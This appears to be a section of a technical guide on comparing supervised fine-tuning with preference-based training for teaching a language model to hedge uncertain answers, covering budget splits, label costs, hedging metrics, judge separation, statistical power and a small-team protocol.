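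### Dividing a fixed budget

Developers rarely have to choose only one method, so a more practical question is how to divide the money between the two. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested different splits in over 1,000 training runs on summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and school mathematics. They used between 100 and 20,000 examples per task, gave 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of them to SFT, and used the rest for preference training, mainly DPO. For each task, the data for both stages was either all human or all synthetic.

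With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. With more examples, the best mix usually had more preference pairs than demonstrations, often about three to one. The split made a large difference on three of the tasks, where 5,000 examples with 25% for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with 75% for SFT.

Training without demonstrations worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often gave only the answer, and DPO did not teach it to set out its steps in the required format. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT first improved mathematics results by 15–20%. A developer faces the same cold-start problem with a model that almost never hedges.

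Raghavendra and colleagues first assumed that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, then simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5. Spending most of the budget on preference pairs remained better unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than pairs. Their own synthetic mathematics data, made with GPT-4o, cost $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per pair. They cite estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 per human demonstration and $0.67 per human-labelled pair.

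A later study suggests that the exact split matters less than this implies. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested the same five splits on four similar tasks, with models of up to 14 billion parameters and with both DPO and GRPO. On most tasks, splits covering 55% to 75% of the possible range came within 10% of the best score. But that tolerance is generous. If the best split reaches 80% accuracy, one that reaches 72% still counts as near-optimal. Wang and colleagues also excluded budgets below 5,000 examples from their main analysis because the results were noisy. The advantage of pure SFT below 1,000 examples falls in that range, so it needs more repeated runs than the other findings.

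Neither study included a behaviour as hard to specify as hedging. *Balancing the Budget* didn't train separate reward models, and most of its data came from public collections rather than from the model in training, so it mainly compares cells A and C. The later study used GRPO, in some cases with a reward model, but it compared different splits between two stages rather than one method against the other.

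### How much the label source can matter

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, show how easily the source of the labels could distort a comparison. They always trained the same way, with SFT on the preferred responses followed by DPO on the full pairs, and varied only the source of the data. They estimated that a human example cost $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness example about one cent, so a $100 budget bought 76 human examples or about 9,800 synthetic ones.

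Human data never outperformed synthetic data at equal cost. On helpfulness, the best human dataset overtook synthetic data for two of the three models, but only at a cost of $13,000. On summarisation, it never matched synthetic data. In one case, training on 230 human examples lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate against reference summaries from 41% to 20%, and the rate returned to its starting level only after about 6,000 examples.

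An experiment that used human demonstrations for SFT and AI-labelled pairs for the reward model could not separate the effect of the method from the effect of this difference in price. It is less certain how large the effect is than that it exists, because a language model judged the results and might favour text that another language model had selected. Banerjee and colleagues checked their judge against two people, both of whom had co-written the paper. On helpfulness, the judge agreed with one person 72% of the time and with the other 76%, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. Each figure comes from only 50 comparisons, so it could be off by about 12 points.

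### Using the same demonstrations for both methods

Another way to equalise the data is to build the reward model from the demonstrations themselves. In *InverseRLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) used GPT-4's responses to prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets as demonstrations. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the harmlessness demonstrations and Gemma 2B on the helpfulness ones, then looked for a way to turn the demonstrations into preference pairs.

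The simplest way to make preference pairs from demonstrations is to mark GPT-4's response as better than the small model's, but the reward model may then learn GPT-4's style. The same problem can arise with any pairs written by two different models. Sun and van der Schaar instead paired samples from the small model before and after SFT, and marked the later ones as better. Because both came from versions of one model, they differed mostly in what SFT had taught. The reward model trained on these pairs worked best of the three they built from demonstrations.

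They then used it to choose among many samples from the SFT model. For comparison, they did the same with an ordinary reward model trained on the datasets' preference pairs. GPT-4 compared the chosen responses with those of the SFT model alone:

| Reward model used for best-of-n | Harmlessness: wins | Losses | Helpfulness: wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from demonstrations | 67.7% | 17.6% | 93.2% | 2.9% |
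| Trained on preference pairs | 48.6% | 25.4% | 94.3% | 2.1% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. In direct comparisons between the two reward models' choices, those of the model built from demonstrations won more often on harmlessness, and those of the ordinary model won slightly more often on helpfulness.

So demonstrations can yield a useful reward model without preference labels. The best-of-n arms drew many samples per prompt, so the table doesn't show that a reward model is better than SFT. A fair test would be to fine-tune the model on the chosen responses and draw one sample from each arm. GPT-4 also wrote the demonstrations that it later judged by proxy, which may have favoured the reward model built from them.

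*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes another imbalance. The usual recipe uses demonstrations only for SFT and preference pairs only for the reward model. The paper's method fits the reward model to both, raising the scores of demonstrations relative to the policy's current responses. With 10,000 demonstrations and either 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, it outscored the usual recipe on the same data. A reward model may therefore do poorly in a comparison because it was trained on only part of the available data.

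### Measures for hedging

No single number captures good hedging, and each common measure has a way of looking good for the wrong reason:

| Measure | What it records | How a poor model can score well |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | The gap between stated confidence and accuracy | By always stating its average accuracy |
| Brier score | The squared error of stated confidence | By knowing more facts |
| Accuracy on answered questions | How often its answers are right when it gives one | By declining most questions |
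| Needless hedges | The share of reliable answers that it hedges | By never hedging |
| Missed hedges | The share of doubtful answers that it states plainly | By always hedging |

The Brier score is hardest to interpret when training changes accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence has a penalty of 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.24. If training raises its accuracy to 80% and it always states 80%, the penalty falls to 0.16, although its stated confidence still doesn't distinguish doubtful answers from reliable ones. A team should therefore report accuracy and AUC alongside the Brier score. Similarly, it should report accuracy on answered questions together with the share of questions answered.

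To count needless and missed hedges, the team has to define a "reliable" answer. One option is to sample each trained model 20 times per question and call its answer reliable if it is right at least 80% of the time. The team has to repeat this after training, because fine-tuning can change what a model knows. To compute ECE or a Brier score for verbal hedges, the team also needs readers to convert the phrases into probabilities.

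The test should include at least one subject missing from the training data, because Cheng and colleagues found that a different method did best when the questions changed. Pairs such as the pub quiz and the plaque would test whether the model also adjusts its hedging to the reader's situation.

### Compare curves, not single points

A model can miss fewer hedges by hedging more often. Suppose an SFT model hedges 10% of its reliable answers and misses 28% of the hedges it should make, while a model trained with a reward hedges 20% and misses 18%. The second model is more cautious, but these figures don't show that its training method is better.

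The team can train the SFT model at several levels of caution. If it misses only 14% of needed hedges when it needlessly hedges 20% of its reliable answers, SFT is the better method at that level. The order might reverse at 5%, so each method needs a curve of missed hedges against needless ones. The developer can then choose a point on the curve based on how much harm each error does. For reward-model training, plotting quality against the KL divergence from the starting model is also useful. Li and colleagues reported this divergence and found that their method stayed closer to the starting model than the usual recipe did.

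### Keep the judge separate from the reward

If the reward model used to train one arm also scores the final test, that arm has an unfair advantage. Suppose each response's reward is its true quality plus an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest-reward response out of 16 raises the average reward by about 2.5 but true quality by only half as much, because it also selects for positive errors. SFT on ordinary demonstrations gains nothing from these errors, so the reward model would exaggerate the difference between the methods.

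Scoring outputs with a second reward model removes only the errors it doesn't share with the first. In Sun and van der Schaar's harmlessness test, public reward models scored the fine-tuned GPT-2 above GPT-4's demonstrations. The researchers note that GPT-4 refused some test prompts, so the higher score may not mean GPT-2 gave better replies.

An answer key is a better way to judge when a model hedges, because tone can't affect the result. To judge the wording of hedges, the team needs people who did not label the training data and do not know which model wrote each reply. Ouyang and colleagues took the first precaution by repeating their evaluation with labellers who had produced none of the training data. These labellers also strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3.

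### How many prompts a test needs

Small tests often can't detect the differences that matter. Suppose one method bluffs on 2% of prompts and the other on 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a test needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts for each method. With p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.04, this is 7.84 · 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140. With 50 prompts each, the expected result is one bluff against two.

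| True rates | Prompts per method |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
| 20% and 22% | 6,500 |

*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares one team's SFT model with its model trained using both SFT and DPO. On 50 of the team's own prompts, the SFT model won 5 comparisons and the other model won 6. On 100 prompts from other teams, the SFT model won 11 and the other model won 9. In all the remaining comparisons, the models tied or both failed, so these results can't establish which model was better.

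The formula assumes that each prompt appears once, so sampling the same 100 prompts ten times does not count as using 1,000 prompts. Testing both methods on the same prompts and comparing their results prompt by prompt usually reduces the number required. But adding prompts doesn't remove random variation between training runs. If repeated runs of the same method vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a two-point difference between the averages of three runs each is still not statistically significant.

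### A protocol for a small team

The following plan tests hedging on short factual questions with one open model of about 8 billion parameters.

1. Write down the main question before training, such as which method misses fewer hedges when 10% of reliable answers carry a hedge. Fix the 80% threshold and the statistical test as well.
2. Collect 2,000 training questions, 500 for choosing settings and 3,000 for the final test, all with reference answers. If 40% of the test questions are doubtful for the model, 1,200 of them can reveal missed hedges, enough to tell a rate of 20% from 25%. Add a similar test set from a new subject.
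3. Sample the starting model 20 times on each training question and record how often it is right.
4. Collect one on-policy and one outside pair per training question, making sure that many pairs contain both a hedged and a plain reply. Show judges the model's success rate and the threshold as well as the reference answer, because the answer alone would favour hedging only below a 50% success rate.
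5. Give every arm the same short warm-up on demonstrations, then train cells A to D, SFT on the reward model's best-of-16 choices, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Include the untrained model with an instruction to hedge when unsure.
6. Allow each arm the same number of trial settings. Then train it at three levels of caution by giving examples with a hedged winner half, normal or double weight, with three runs at each level.
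7. Draw one response per test question from every model. Use the answer key to plot missed against needless hedges, and report the other measures beside the curves.
8. Ask new judges to compare about 400 pairs of replies that give the same answer with a similar degree of doubt, without telling them which method produced each. This measures the wording of the hedges to within about five percentage points.
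9. Report the labels, money, computation and samples that each arm used, including failed trials.

At $0.67 per comparison, the 4,000 training labels would cost about $2,700. Wang and colleagues put the computing cost of DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model at about $0.0003 per example when training only a small set of added weights. At that rate, the 36 final runs for cells A to D would cost about $20. Reinforcement learning would cost more because it generates text throughout training. A team that can't afford it can leave it out and still learn whether comparison, on-policy text or the reward model's selections improved the hedging.
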